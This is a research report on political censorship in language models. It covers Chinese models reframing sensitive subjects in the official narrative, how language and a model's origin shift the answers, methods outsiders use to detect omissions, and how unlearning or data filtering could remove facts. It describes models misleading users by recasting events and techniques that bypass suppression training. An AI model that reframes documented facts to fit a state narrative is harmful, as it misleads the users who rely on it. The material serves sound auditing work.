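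In about half of these trials, the model had to describe one of 200 pictures related to Chinese politics. For 52 subjects, the researchers compared showing a picture with naming the subject in text, for example by asking for an introduction to the Hong Kong activist Agnes Chow. They also removed detail from 14 famous images in various ways, in the most extreme case leaving only a silhouette.

They scored each answer on six measures:

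- whether the model refused
- whether it gave the expected facts, without errors
- whether its description matched the picture
- whether it advanced the official narrative
- whether it answered in the language of the question
- how long the answer was

Software counted the characters. For everything else, two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each assessed all 21,708 answers, and three human experts labelled a sample of 200. The main results use Claude's labels.

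Both judges were cautious about reframing. When Claude identified it, the majority of the humans agreed 86% of the time, but Claude caught only 44% of the cases that the humans found. GPT-5.5 did slightly better, at 95% and 46%. Claude found reframing in 10.9% of all the answers. If its performance on the sample held for the whole set, the human experts would have found about twice as much:

10.9% × 0.86 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 21%

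This estimate is rough because the experts often disagreed about reframing, and the researchers chose the sample to cover every model and task rather than to represent the full set.

Models most often replaced a sensitive subject with something harmless, which they did in 75% of reframed answers. They described a detention facility as a vocational training centre, and the flag of the Republic of China as "a flag of Taiwan Province". About half the reframed answers openly endorsed the official position, 15% deflected, and some used more than one of these techniques.

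When a reframed answer failed the test of facts, the model had invented or relabelled something in 57% of cases, compared with 13% for other failed answers, which mostly left things out. The ordinary vagueness of a small model shown an unfamiliar photograph therefore does not fully explain reframing.

Keyword searches are almost useless for finding reframed answers. Yang and colleagues searched for common refusal phrases and caught 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the reframed answers. Pan and Xu counted refusals with a similar method, so a model could have repeated the official account at length without raising its refusal rate.

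Naming a subject in text produced far more evasion than showing a picture of it. The models reframed their answers to 36.5% of the text questions and refused 25%, compared with 9.8% and 1.4% for pictures of the same subjects. This may be partly because a model that doesn't recognise an activist's face has no reason to refuse or reframe its answer. The text questions are closer to what most people type into a chatbot, so the 10.9% average is probably too low for ordinary use.

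Recognition appears to matter more than visible detail. Models reframed 9 of 54 descriptions of a silhouette made from a picture of the 1989 hunger strike, but none of their descriptions of the silhouettes of a cat, a child and a formal portrait.

### How language and origin change the answers

The models reframed 5.9% of their English answers and 16% of their Chinese ones. Yang and colleagues calculate that Chinese roughly triples the odds of reframing, which is easy to misread. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a model reframes 10% of its English answers:

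- Odds in English: 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 1/9
- Odds in Chinese: 3 × 1/9 = 1/3
- Share of Chinese answers: 1/3 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 1/4

If the odds of reframing an answer are three times as high in Chinese as in English, a model that reframes 10% of its English answers would reframe 25% of its Chinese answers, not 30%. The difference matters more at higher rates. A model that reframes half its English answers would reframe 75% in Chinese, whereas tripling the share would give an impossible 150%. After adjusting for the task and the model's origin, Yang and colleagues estimated that the odds were 3.67 times as high in Chinese as in English.

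All nine models, including the two foreign ones, reframed more in Chinese than in English. The refusal rate was slightly lower in Chinese, at 3.4% compared with 4.9% in English. Willison (2024) described an earlier case in which a tester asked Qwen 2 the same questions in both languages and found over 80% fewer refusals in Chinese. Some of the Chinese replies were lectures or nationalist propaganda, however, so counting only refusals would have made Qwen 2 seem freer in Chinese.

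Other tests mostly support the finding that the language of a question affects the slant of the answer. Ozerov found that most models gave answers more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the differences were much larger for Chinese models. In May 2025, the public project SpeechMap tested an earlier generation of Qwen and found the most thorough censorship in Chinese, some in English and only patchy censorship in Finnish. A user's location seems to matter less than the language. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which three Chinese chatbots, questioned in simplified Chinese through accounts set to New York, still kept strictly to Beijing's narratives.

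China Media Project's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* describes one exception, which came from asking Qwen in three languages whether negative foreign opinion of China was a threat to national security. The Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how the government tries to manage opinion, while the English answer followed the leadership's priorities more closely. This was only one question, but anyone exporting propaganda would have good reason to care most about English.

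The evidence that Chinese models reframe more than foreign ones is less solid. Claude classified 12.9% of the Chinese models' answers as reframed and 4.0% of the foreign models' answers, a ratio of more than three. Labels from GPT-5.5 and the human majority both gave a ratio of only about 1.6. The test included just two foreign models, and the difference was not statistically significant after Yang and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The direction of the difference is still fairly convincing, because all seven Chinese models reframed more than either foreign one when questioned in Chinese.

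Comparing the pictures by subject provides better evidence. On 155 pictures with a history of censorship, Chinese models reframed 18.4% of their answers and foreign models 5.9%. On 45 politically safer pictures, such as the standard portrait of Mao, the rates were 3.5% and 0.4%. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was about four times as large on the sensitive pictures, but it should have been similar in both groups if the Chinese models were simply worse at describing pictures. In GPT-5.5's labels, the same pattern was about half as large and not statistically significant.

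Origin and language mattered about equally in the picture study, but origin mattered far more than language in Pan and Xu's study. The two studies used different models and tasks, and also measured different behaviour. Developers probably have to train models deliberately to refuse, but models can also learn slanted descriptions from Chinese text. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effects of training text and post-training.

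### Four generations of Qwen

Yang and colleagues' most striking result comes from four successive Alibaba models. Each gave 2,412 answers to the same tasks.

| Model | Released | Refused | Reframed | Median length in characters, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
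| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Refusals fell by about half between the oldest model and the newest, while reframing rose almost sevenfold. The share of reframed answers that openly endorsed the official position also rose, from 47% to 75%.

Alibaba changed other things at the same time. The models grew from 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the last has a different architecture, which may explain why its refusals went up again. Qwen3.5 was tested with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so that isn't the cause. But a longer answer has more room for a sentence of official commentary, and a better model recognises more of the people and places in an image. An older model that recognised only "a man in front of some vehicles" would have had nothing to recast. Some of the increase could come from better vision rather than a change in political training.

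Four models are also too few to prove a trend. Even when the rates rise at every step, as they did here, a standard test gives a p-value of 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Testing several sizes of the same generation would help separate the effect of size from that of training.

The shift from refusal to reframing is well supported for Alibaba's Qwen and fits what Ozerov found in most recent Chinese models, but DeepSeek's models don't follow it. On the questions that DeepSeek's R1 suppressed, Naseh and colleagues mostly saw canned praise of China's position rather than refusals. According to Jarvis AI, Aleph Alpha found in September 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the sensitive questions it was asked. The two tests used very different questions, so the comparison is loose, but DeepSeek may have moved from reframing to refusal, the reverse of Qwen's shift.

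### Which requests models refuse

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* describes experiments on ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. The results show what triggers refusals, but not how often models withhold historical events, because the researchers asked for help with political activities rather than for facts about the past.

The main experiment used 216 requests from an imaginary citizen, with 12 versions for each of 18 topics, all for lawful and nonviolent activities. A request either involved organising other people or only expressed an opinion, and either supported or opposed the government. Each of these four combinations had a version set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. Only the cities and the name of the government changed between settings, so a request about Beijing and Shanghai became one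 about Washington and Atlanta, or about the fictional Kingsport and Fairhaven.

Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a request set in China than the same request set in a foreign or fictional place. The foreign and fictional versions had nearly equal refusal rates, so naming a place did not by itself trigger refusals. General caution can't explain the difference either, because an overcautious model should refuse to help with a petition in Atlanta as often as with one in China. The same models were also especially likely to refuse to help organise people, even in support of the government.

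The Chinese models also refused many requests that only criticised the government and involved no organising, so their refusals were broader than a fear of collective action would require. Confusion between the two was apparently not the reason, because the models could distinguish criticism from organising when the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out.

Comparing countries gave a much weaker result. The study matched 58 political requests with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity, and compared four Chinese models with four American ones. The gap in refusals between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produced a difference at least that large (p = 0.243), so the result could easily come from the choice of models.

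Two AI reviewers coded the main experiment, and their joint decisions closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480 responses. Other findings are more preliminary. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models declined outright less often and deflected more often. When they reworded requests that had been refused, the strictest models were not the hardest to get around.

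### Why fewer refusals do not mean less censorship

Suppose an old model receives 100 questions about suppressed events, refuses 40 and answers the other 60 honestly. Its successor refuses only 10, recasts 50 and answers 40 honestly. The refusal rate has fallen from 40% to 10%, but the share of honest answers has also fallen, from 60% to 40%.

Something similar may have happened with Qwen. If hardly any answers counted as both refused and reframed, the combined share of the two rose from about 14% in the oldest of the four models to about 38% in the newest. A company that published only its refusal rate could have presented this as progress. Chinese developers have a reason to prefer reframing to refusing, since official tests limit how many questions about China's history and system a model may refuse.

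A lower refusal rate can also come from a change in the test. Asking in Chinese instead of English, or showing a picture instead of naming its subject, can reduce refusals without making the model any more honest. The measured rate can also fall without any gain in honesty if the model starts deflecting instead of refusing and the tester counts only explicit refusals.

Sometimes fewer refusals do mean more openness. GLM-5.3 Flash's answer about human rights, for example, is not reframing. Comparing answers with the documented facts shows which ones are more open. An answer about June 1989 improves on a refusal if it mentions the shooting, the deaths and the disputed toll, but not if it instead describes the restoration of order.

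Reframing is probably also worse than refusal for the people who most need the information. Pan and Xu point out that well-informed users often ask sensitive questions just to test a chatbot, and learn little from the reply. Someone who has never heard of the massacre relies much more on the answer and has little reason to doubt it if it is fluent. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refuses most sensitive questions, may therefore mislead fewer people than a Qwen model that answers nearly all of them.

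## How outsiders can detect an omission

An outside tester who suspects a mandated omission has three questions to answer. Is a documented fact missing from the model's answers? Does the model know the fact, meaning that it could produce it without anyone supplying it? And did a state cause the gap? A model may leave out the dead of June 1989 because its training text barely covered them, because its developer trained it to keep quiet, or because it was giving a short answer. All three can produce the same sentence on the screen, so testers need different methods for different questions:

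| Method | Is a fact missing? | Does the model know it? | Did a state cause the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist of expected facts | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison with foreign models | Yes, if their answers are complete | No | A hint at most |
| Same question in two languages | Yes, if only one answer has the fact | Yes, in the same case | No |
| Automated search for refused subjects | Refusals only | No | No |
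| Techniques that draw out hidden facts | No | Yes, when they succeed | No |
| Comparison of reasoning and answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sensitive questions against neutral ones | No | No | Partly |
| Rule changes and leaked instructions | No | No | Yes, in the best case |

### Checklists of expected facts

Listing the facts a good answer must contain is slow by hand, so Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) automated it in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They had GPT-4.1-mini, an American model, answer 90 questions about subjects censored in China, 20 times each. Software split the answers into single facts and merged the duplicates. They kept a fact if it appeared at least three times and a second American model confirmed it. This produced over 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. The list for a question about how people commemorate 4 June included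 candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the picture of Tank Man.

Checking answers against a long list of facts causes false alarms, because few good answers mention 17 facts. In the picture study by Yang and colleagues, most answers left out something on the list, usually harmlessly. A short list avoids this but misses partial omissions. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate only if it lacked the key components, so an answer could avoid that label by naming the right person, even if it left out a great deal. For June 1989, a sensible compromise would be to require the few facts without which an answer misleads, above all that the army shot civilians.

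A list written by a model also inherits that model's gaps. If GPT-4.1-mini leaves an event off the list, other models can't be penalized for omitting it. This hardly matters for Tiananmen, which is well documented, but it could matter for a small-town protest that only a few Chinese websites reported.

Some testers also discard refusals before scoring. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice in tests for nationality bias. In one set of prompts, a model refused those about North Koreans 2.15 times as often as those about Americans, and discarding the refusals hid the difference. Even with the refusals included, none of the seven scoring tools detected the disparity, and one rated refusals as free of bias. Testers therefore have to count refusals separately.

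### Errors by AI judges

Tests with thousands of answers usually rely on another model to judge the answers, and such judges can flag too little or too much. Yang and colleagues' AI judges missed more than half of the reframing that human experts found. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that AI judges flagged political framing two to three times as often as people did. No general correction will fix both errors, so testers need people to label a sample of answers from the same test.

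Agreement between AI judges is weak evidence that their verdicts are correct. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* used three AI judges to sort answers by how fully a model had refused. GPT-4o agreed with the majority verdict 97% of the time on answers from one model but only 86% on answers from another. Both figures overstate its agreement with the other judges, because its own vote counted toward the majority. Judges trained on similar text may also all miss the same thing.

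False alarms do the most damage when real omissions are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers contain a real omission, and a judge catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990:

- Real omissions flagged: 9
- False alarms: 0.05 × 990 ≈ 50
- Share of flagged answers that are real: 9 ÷ 59 ≈ 15%

A tester who published the 59 flagged answers without checking them would be wrong about most of them.

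### Comparison with models from other countries

Every model leaves things out, so testers compare the suspected model with models from elsewhere. If American and French models omit the same detail, it was probably left out because it is minor. But the comparison models aren't neutral either. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) measured how favourably 19 models described 3,991 political figures. The descriptions differed by the models' region and by language, and American models also differed among themselves, mainly over progressive values. A comparison that used only American models would miss any omission they share.

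The result can depend on which models researchers compare. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, the extra gap between Chinese and American models on political requests fell from 18.4 points to −0.9 when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini, two of the four American models.

Testers who have the weights of two models can compare the models' internal activity instead of their outputs. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, built a tool that separates the patterns of internal activity two models share from those found in only one. Without being given a list of political subjects, the tool found a pattern linked to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and in a DeepSeek model built on it, and one linked to American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama. Testers can use such a pattern to decide where to look, but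 it doesn't identify which facts are missing.

A similar audit, *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), warns that its political finding holds only relative to the models it used for comparison. Its developers withheld their test prompts and the models' answers, partly because publishing them could endanger collaborators with ties to the countries concerned. That's a good reason, but outsiders can't check the result without the prompts and answers.

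### The same question in two languages

Asking one model the same question in two languages removes the need to choose a comparison model, because both answers come from the same weights. If a fact appears in the English answer but not in the Chinese one, the weights evidently encode that fact.

Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, used this method on the status of Taiwan, which has its own elected government but which Beijing claims as part of China. In February 2026 Ko put ten questions, such as "Who governs Taiwan?" and "Is Taiwan a country?", to 17 models in English and in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. An answer failed if it used a stock phrase from Beijing's position, such as "province of China", if it dodged the question, or if it didn't acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. These are five of the results:

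| Model | Passed in Chinese (of 10) | Passed in English (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |

Ko writes that 15 of the 17 models showed language bias, but only 12 of those 15 have different scores in the two languages. The other three are Llama 3.3, with 9 in both, and Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1, with 0 in both. The method's main weakness is that a model that gives the official line in every language looks perfectly consistent, as those zeros show. Ko therefore multiplies consistency by the lower of the two scores. DeepSeek Chat got the same verdict in both languages on 60% of the questions and passed only 10% in English, so its combined score is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

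The paper's boldest claim is that Chinese models do worse in English, which Ko thinks may reflect propaganda aimed at foreigners. The evidence is weak. Only three of the six Chinese models did worse in English, two of them by a single question. DeepSeek Chat's drop from 5 to 1 is the only difference Ko found statistically significant (p = 0.046), and it comes from just four questions. An exact version of the same test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives p = 0.125. The script could also explain the drop. Ko's Chinese questions used traditional characters, and most text in those characters comes from Taiwan and Hong Kong, so the questions may have led the models towards Taiwanese sources. Ko acknowledges that the script may matter and calls the propaganda explanation speculative.

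The reference answers are also contested. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, did the scoring, with a second reviewer for ambiguous cases. Who is president of Taiwan is a matter of record, but whether Taiwan is a country depends partly on the definition, since most governments don't recognise it as one. A model that describes that dispute accurately but takes no side could fail Ko's test without omitting any documented fact. A fairer benchmark would ask for facts that any informed person would accept, such as that Taiwan elects its own president, that Beijing has never governed it and that few states recognise it. It would score opinions about sovereignty separately.

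### Searching for subjects nobody listed

All these comparisons depend on the tester's choice of questions, which usually come from known censorship, such as deleted posts and blocked web pages. A Chinese company chooses most of its own forbidden keywords and has to update them every week, so a list of questions based on old deletions will miss recent scandals. It will also miss topics that the company blocked because it was overly cautious, such as a section of the Great Wall.

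*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses a language model to find the subjects that model refuses to discuss. The program supplies the opening words of the model's reply, and the model continues with a list of sensitive subjects. The program removes duplicates, then has the model write and answer several requests about each subject. If the model refuses at least half of the requests, the program records the subject as forbidden and uses it to start another round.

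To see how much the program misses, Rager and colleagues tried it on Tulu 3, an open model whose developers have published the 36 subjects on which they trained it to refuse. According to the paper's summary, the program found 31 of them in 1,000 prompts, though the detailed results add up to 30. The researchers found 28 with fewer prompts by simply asking the model what it wouldn't discuss. The program was far more useful on a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. It found refusals about Taiwan, Tibet, human rights and censorship, none of which came up when the researchers asked the model directly.

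That result seems to conflict with the finding by Naseh and colleagues that models distilled from R1 suppressed almost nothing, but the two studies measured different things. A program that searches for refusals can find a handful of forbidden subjects even in a model that answers nearly every question on a fixed list. Such a search shows that refusals exist but doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would meet them.

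Rager and colleagues also examined R1 1776, a version of the same model that the search company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship. Perplexity had tested it with a fixed set of questions and found no censorship. The program found ten groups of politically sensitive subjects, including the events of 1989, that a compressed copy of the model still refused to discuss. A compressed copy stores each weight less precisely to save memory. The full version refused none of these subjects. Perplexity had tested the full version but was serving the compressed one to customers, a mistake it had fixed by 8 April 2025.

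Rager and colleagues present this case as a failure of fixed tests, but it is at least as much a failure to test the right copy. One question about Tiananmen would have exposed the problem in the copy customers used.

The search detects only refusals, so it would miss a model that reframes everything instead. It requires a service that lets outsiders write the start of the model's reply, which OpenAI, Google and xAI did not offer when the paper appeared. It also cannot show whether a developer trained a refusal deliberately or the model picked it up by accident.

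### Drawing out what the model knows

A model may omit a fact because it never learned it. Casademunt and colleagues tested this by looking for ways to get censored models to produce facts they normally withhold.

The researchers chose difficult questions. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tiananmen, and one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models answered each of them five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, used 10 to adjust their techniques and tested them on the other 90. They also favored questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully over questions that it always refused. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how these models answer ordinary questions about China.

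The clearest result came from a small Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, which revealed 26% of the reference facts over ten answers to each question. A fact counted as revealed if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. The share rose to 73% after the model received extra honesty training on examples unrelated to the censored subjects.

The training could not have taught the model what happened in Xinjiang or Beijing, so nearly all of those additional facts must already have been in its weights. Casademunt and colleagues also considered whether facts might have come from the Western models that wrote some of the training examples. That is unlikely, because examples written by the censored models themselves generally worked better.

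Two other techniques worked well without changing the weights. One has the model continue a piece of text instead of answering as an assistant. The other puts truthful answers to unrelated questions into the conversation first. Both also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which had all initially scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. No technique removed every false answer from any model.

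It isn't entirely clear why these methods work. Even adding unrelated exchanges to the conversation made answers more truthful, as did extra training on ordinary chat, so the techniques may disrupt the censorship training more than they encourage honesty. An auditor can use the result either way, because no technique can bring out a fact that isn't in the weights.

A correct answer can also be a guess, so specific details are better evidence that a model has the information than plausible general ones. A model with no information about 4 June might still suggest candles as a symbol of mourning, but it would be unlikely to come up with the Goddess of Democracy.

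When these techniques fail to recover a fact, the reason is unclear. The small Qwen model still didn't reveal 27% of the facts after honesty training. It may never have learned them, or the training may not have overcome the suppression. The techniques would also find nothing if a developer had erased a fact from the model rather than suppressed it.

Casademunt and colleagues then asked the censored models to judge whether their own answers were false. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, the censored models did nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini, which has no such censorship. An auditor without a list of reference facts could therefore use a model's own verdicts to decide which answers to check first.

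How the auditor asks matters a great deal, however. When the researchers asked the small Qwen model directly whether its last answer contained mistakes, it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. They also excluded answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed, so the test leaves out many of the half-true answers that are hardest to judge.

### How many times to ask

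Because a model's answers vary, a tester who asks once can easily miss a fact that the model knows. If the model tells the truth with probability *p* each time, the chance of at least one true answer in *n* separate conversations is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a model that tells the truth one time in ten:

- 10 conversations: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%
- 30 conversations: 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

Thirty conversations are enough for most purposes if the model gives a true answer this often. If it gives one only once in a hundred conversations, thirty conversations have just a 26% chance of including a true answer, and a tester would need about 300 for a 95% chance. A tester who gets no true answers in thirty tries can conclude that the model rarely gives a true answer to that question, but not that it lacks the information.

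Asking many times also gives the model more chances to guess correctly. If it invents a new death toll in every conversation, one may well fall within the range historians accept. The rule Casademunt and colleagues used guards against this by requiring more correct statements than contradictions.

One true answer in ten tries shows that the model contains the fact, but most people ask only once, and nine out of ten of them would not get the true answer.

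### Reasoning that contains the missing fact

When a model writes out its reasoning, a tester can check whether a fact in the reasoning is missing from the answer. In early 2025 Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara did this with DeepSeek-R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. For comparison, they added 20 topics that should not trouble Chinese censors, such as the assassination of Shinzo Abe and global warming.

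DeepSeek's service returned an error or a blank for 12 of the 646 topics. For another 72, or about 11%, the reasoning contained keywords from the topic but the answer contained none of them. Neither happened with any of the 20 comparison topics. Answers omitted the keywords more often for questions about specific events than for questions about general issues, and the subjects most affected were legal institutions, politics and history.

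Counting keywords is crude because it treats an answer as an omission if it discusses the event in different words, but not if it names the event and then gives the official account. The 72 cases are worth a closer look, but they don't reliably measure how much R1 suppressed.

The three researchers also tried to work out what R1 would have written without interference. They gave its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, a related model, and treated V3's reply as the expected answer. R1's real answers more often lacked words such as "transparency", "government" and "data". This comparison is weaker than the one between R1's reasoning and its answer, both of which R1 writes, because some of the missing words may only reflect a difference in style between the two models. The word missing most often was one for "review" or "comment", which is weak evidence of censorship.

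The method fails when there is no reasoning to read. In the DeepSeek model that Rager and colleagues examined, nearly all refusals followed an empty reasoning section. Empty reasoning doesn't prove censorship, because it also came before short, harmless answers and before longer ones that followed the Party's position. A tester may be able to use recorded network traffic instead if the service hid an answer that the model had already written.

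### The argument that a state caused the gap

Even a tester who has shown that a model knows a fact and withholds it has not shown that a government is responsible. For Chinese models, the usual argument has six premises:

1. Chinese models withhold more than foreign ones on subjects that the Chinese state censors.
2. The gap is much smaller on neutral questions.
3. Differences in training data can't explain this pattern.
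4. Differences in capability can't explain it.
5. Differences in what customers want can't explain it.
6. Chinese rules demand such omissions, and officials enforce them.

If all six are true, the rules are probably responsible for much of the gap. The first two come down to a subtraction. Suppose Chinese models refuse 40% of sensitive questions and 6% of neutral ones, while foreign models refuse 4% and 2%:

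- Gap on sensitive questions: 40 − 4 = 36 points
- Gap on neutral questions: 6 − 2 = 4 points
- Difference: 36 − 4 = 32 points

Subtracting the gap on neutral topics removes the effect of anything that makes Chinese models worse or more cautious on every topic. Pan and Xu found this kind of pattern in refusals, and Yang and colleagues found it in reframed descriptions of pictures.

A lack of capability is the easiest rival explanation to reject, because a model's ability shouldn't depend on where a question is set. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Chinese models refused 86% of requests for help with political activity set in China, but 24% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy.

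Only part of that 62-point gap is due to Chinese rules. American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad, although no Chinese regulator had to approve these models. They may have treated organising in China as dangerous for the user. Subtracting their 23 points leaves about 39 specific to the Chinese models. The gap between settings was also much smaller when the researchers asked in Chinese, partly because the models deflected in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

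Training data is harder to rule out as the cause. Pan and Xu found that language mattered less than country of origin, which is evidence against this explanation, but a model can learn something from Chinese text and repeat it in English. The results from Casademunt and colleagues help because a model that can produce a fact doesn't omit it for lack of training text. Yet a model may have been trained on both the fact and the official account, and repeat the official account because it appeared more often.

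The weakest step is ruling out customer preferences as the cause. A small gap on neutral questions rules out a general preference, such as one for shorter answers, but not patriotism. Patriotic customers would object most to answers about Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xinjiang, which the state also censors. Chinese models' reluctance to help organise people, even in support of the government, is better evidence because it is hard to explain by customer preferences. They refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 24% of requests that only expressed support.

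Documents support the last premise. They include the rules themselves and the internet regulator's report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, which Pan and Xu quote. According to the regulator, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and companies including Qihoo 360 improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. The report shows that official pressure changed what companies did, but it does not connect the changes to any particular fact.

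Pan and Xu warn that their study does not prove that Chinese regulation caused the differences they found. They compared existing models, and companies in different countries differ in their training data, staff, investors and customers as well as their regulators. Researchers cannot isolate the effect of regulation by putting only one of two identical companies under Chinese law.

### What would prove it

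A change in the rules comes closest to an experiment. A tester could put the same questions, both sensitive and neutral, to Chinese and foreign developers' models from before and after a new rule. If only the Chinese models' answers changed, and only on sensitive subjects, the rule would be the most likely reason. Pan and Xu had only one Chinese model based on a version older than the 2023 measures, but old open-weight models can still be downloaded, so others could repeat the comparison with more of them. The main difficulty is that developers change many things between versions and may start to comply before a rule takes effect.

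Researchers could run a before-and-after study in Russia, where draft rules for testing models would take effect in March 2027. They could ask YandexGPT and GigaChat about Bucha and the Soviet invasion of Poland now, save the answers, and repeat the questions after the rules take effect. The official test is voluntary, so models from any company that skips it would provide a rough comparison.

Sudden political events can serve the same purpose over a few days. When a senior official falls from favour, the date is usually public. If a chatbot answered questions about that official on Monday and blocked them on Thursday, while a downloaded copy of the model still answered them, the company must have changed its service in between. A weak model or gaps in its training text could not explain the change.

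Leaked instructions would be the most direct proof. A company's own keyword list or guidelines for its raters would show that it removed a fact on purpose, but not whether the government wanted this. An order from the regulator would show that the government wanted the fact removed, though the company might not have obeyed. The strongest case would combine an official instruction that names the fact with dated answers showing that the model stopped stating it soon afterwards. No one has yet published that combination for a Chinese model.

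## Whether removal tools give censors more power

An omission is easier to expose when the model still contains the missing fact, as the Chinese models tested so far largely do. Removal tools, which are meant to take knowledge out of a model, could eliminate that evidence. Safety researchers develop them mainly to stop models from helping people make weapons or break into computers, but a government could use them to remove historical facts. They currently add little to what censors can already do about an event as famous as the Tiananmen massacre, but they could add much more for an event that few people outside the country have heard of.

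### The four parts of censorship capacity

Censorship capacity, a state's ability to keep a fact from a model's users, has four parts:

- Completeness is how rarely the fact gets through, however users ask.
- Cost covers money, computing power and expertise, and any damage to the model's other abilities.
- Durability is how well the omission survives when someone else downloads and retrains the model.
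- Invisibility is how hard it is for users and auditors to notice the gap.

A government that controls every chatbot its citizens can use has little need for removal that survives retraining, because few citizens will ever retrain a model. Durability matters more when a company publishes its model's weights.

For June 1989, the main methods compare roughly like this:

| Method | Completeness | Cost | Durability | Invisibility |
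|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service filter | High for direct questions, lower for indirect ones | Very low | None in a downloaded copy | Low |
| Post-training | Moderate, since the model sometimes answers anyway | Low to moderate | Low | Low for refusals, high for reframing |
| Unlearning | Moderate | Low to moderate | Low | Moderate, since damaged answers can look odd |
| Weight editing | Low, since each edit changes one statement | Low per statement | Probably low | High until someone asks a related question |
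| Filtering of pre-training data | High only if the filter finds nearly every trace | Low for a new model, very high for an existing one | Moderate | High |

Most experiments on unlearning and data filtering concern biology, medicine or invented facts, so the ratings for June 1989 are partly inference.

### How each method works

A service filter blocks text without changing the model. A few dozen post-training examples can teach a model to withhold a subject, as Naseh and colleagues showed with Taiwan. The other three methods target the model's knowledge itself.

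Unlearning starts from a finished model and two collections of text, one that the model should forget and one that it should keep. In its simplest form, the developer trains the model further to make this quantity as small as possible:

*L*(*θ*) = *K*(*θ*) − *λF*(*θ*)

*θ* stands for the model's weights, *K* is its average error when predicting the text to keep, and *F* is its average error on the text to forget. *λ* sets how much forgetting matters. Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and both errors start at 2, so *L* is 2 − 1 = 1. If training raises *F* to 4 and *K* to 2.2, *L* falls to 2.2 − 2 = 0.2. This counts as an improvement under the formula, even though the model has become slightly worse at predicting the text to keep.

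Since *F* has no upper limit, training can also keep reducing *L* until the model writes gibberish. Some newer methods scramble the model's internal activity instead. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested one called RMU in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. It pushes the activity triggered by unwanted text towards a random pattern while keeping the activity for other text steady.

Weight editing is narrower and needs no large training run. The developer finds the layers that most affect how the model completes a particular sentence, such as one about what the army did on the night of 3 June, and calculates a small change to their weights that makes a different ending more likely. The developer then checks that the model still completes unrelated sentences as before. But the model has also learned about other facts connected to the Tiananmen massacre, such as Tank Man, the vigils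 in Hong Kong and the officials who lost their posts. An edit to one statement can leave these intact, and the resulting contradictions would help an auditor detect the edit.

Data filtering removes material before a model is trained on it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used it to keep models from learning about biological threats. They had an existing model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of the training documents passed this check. A trained classifier could review the rest and remove only those about dangerous biology. In a stricter version, they removed every document that failed the keyword check, or 8.4% of the main training data. They then trained models from scratch on what remained.

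A censor could use the same procedure with a different set of documents. Chinese rules already require companies to filter their training data by keyword and classifier.

### How easily unlearned knowledge returns

Unlearning often suppresses one way of giving an answer without removing the knowledge behind it. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes multiple-choice tests on models that had apparently forgotten certain answers. On one set of science questions, the models got 25% of the "forgotten" questions right when the options appeared in a different order, compared with 6% for a model retrained without the material. On another set, the figures were 9% and 7%, so the weakness doesn't show up everywhere.

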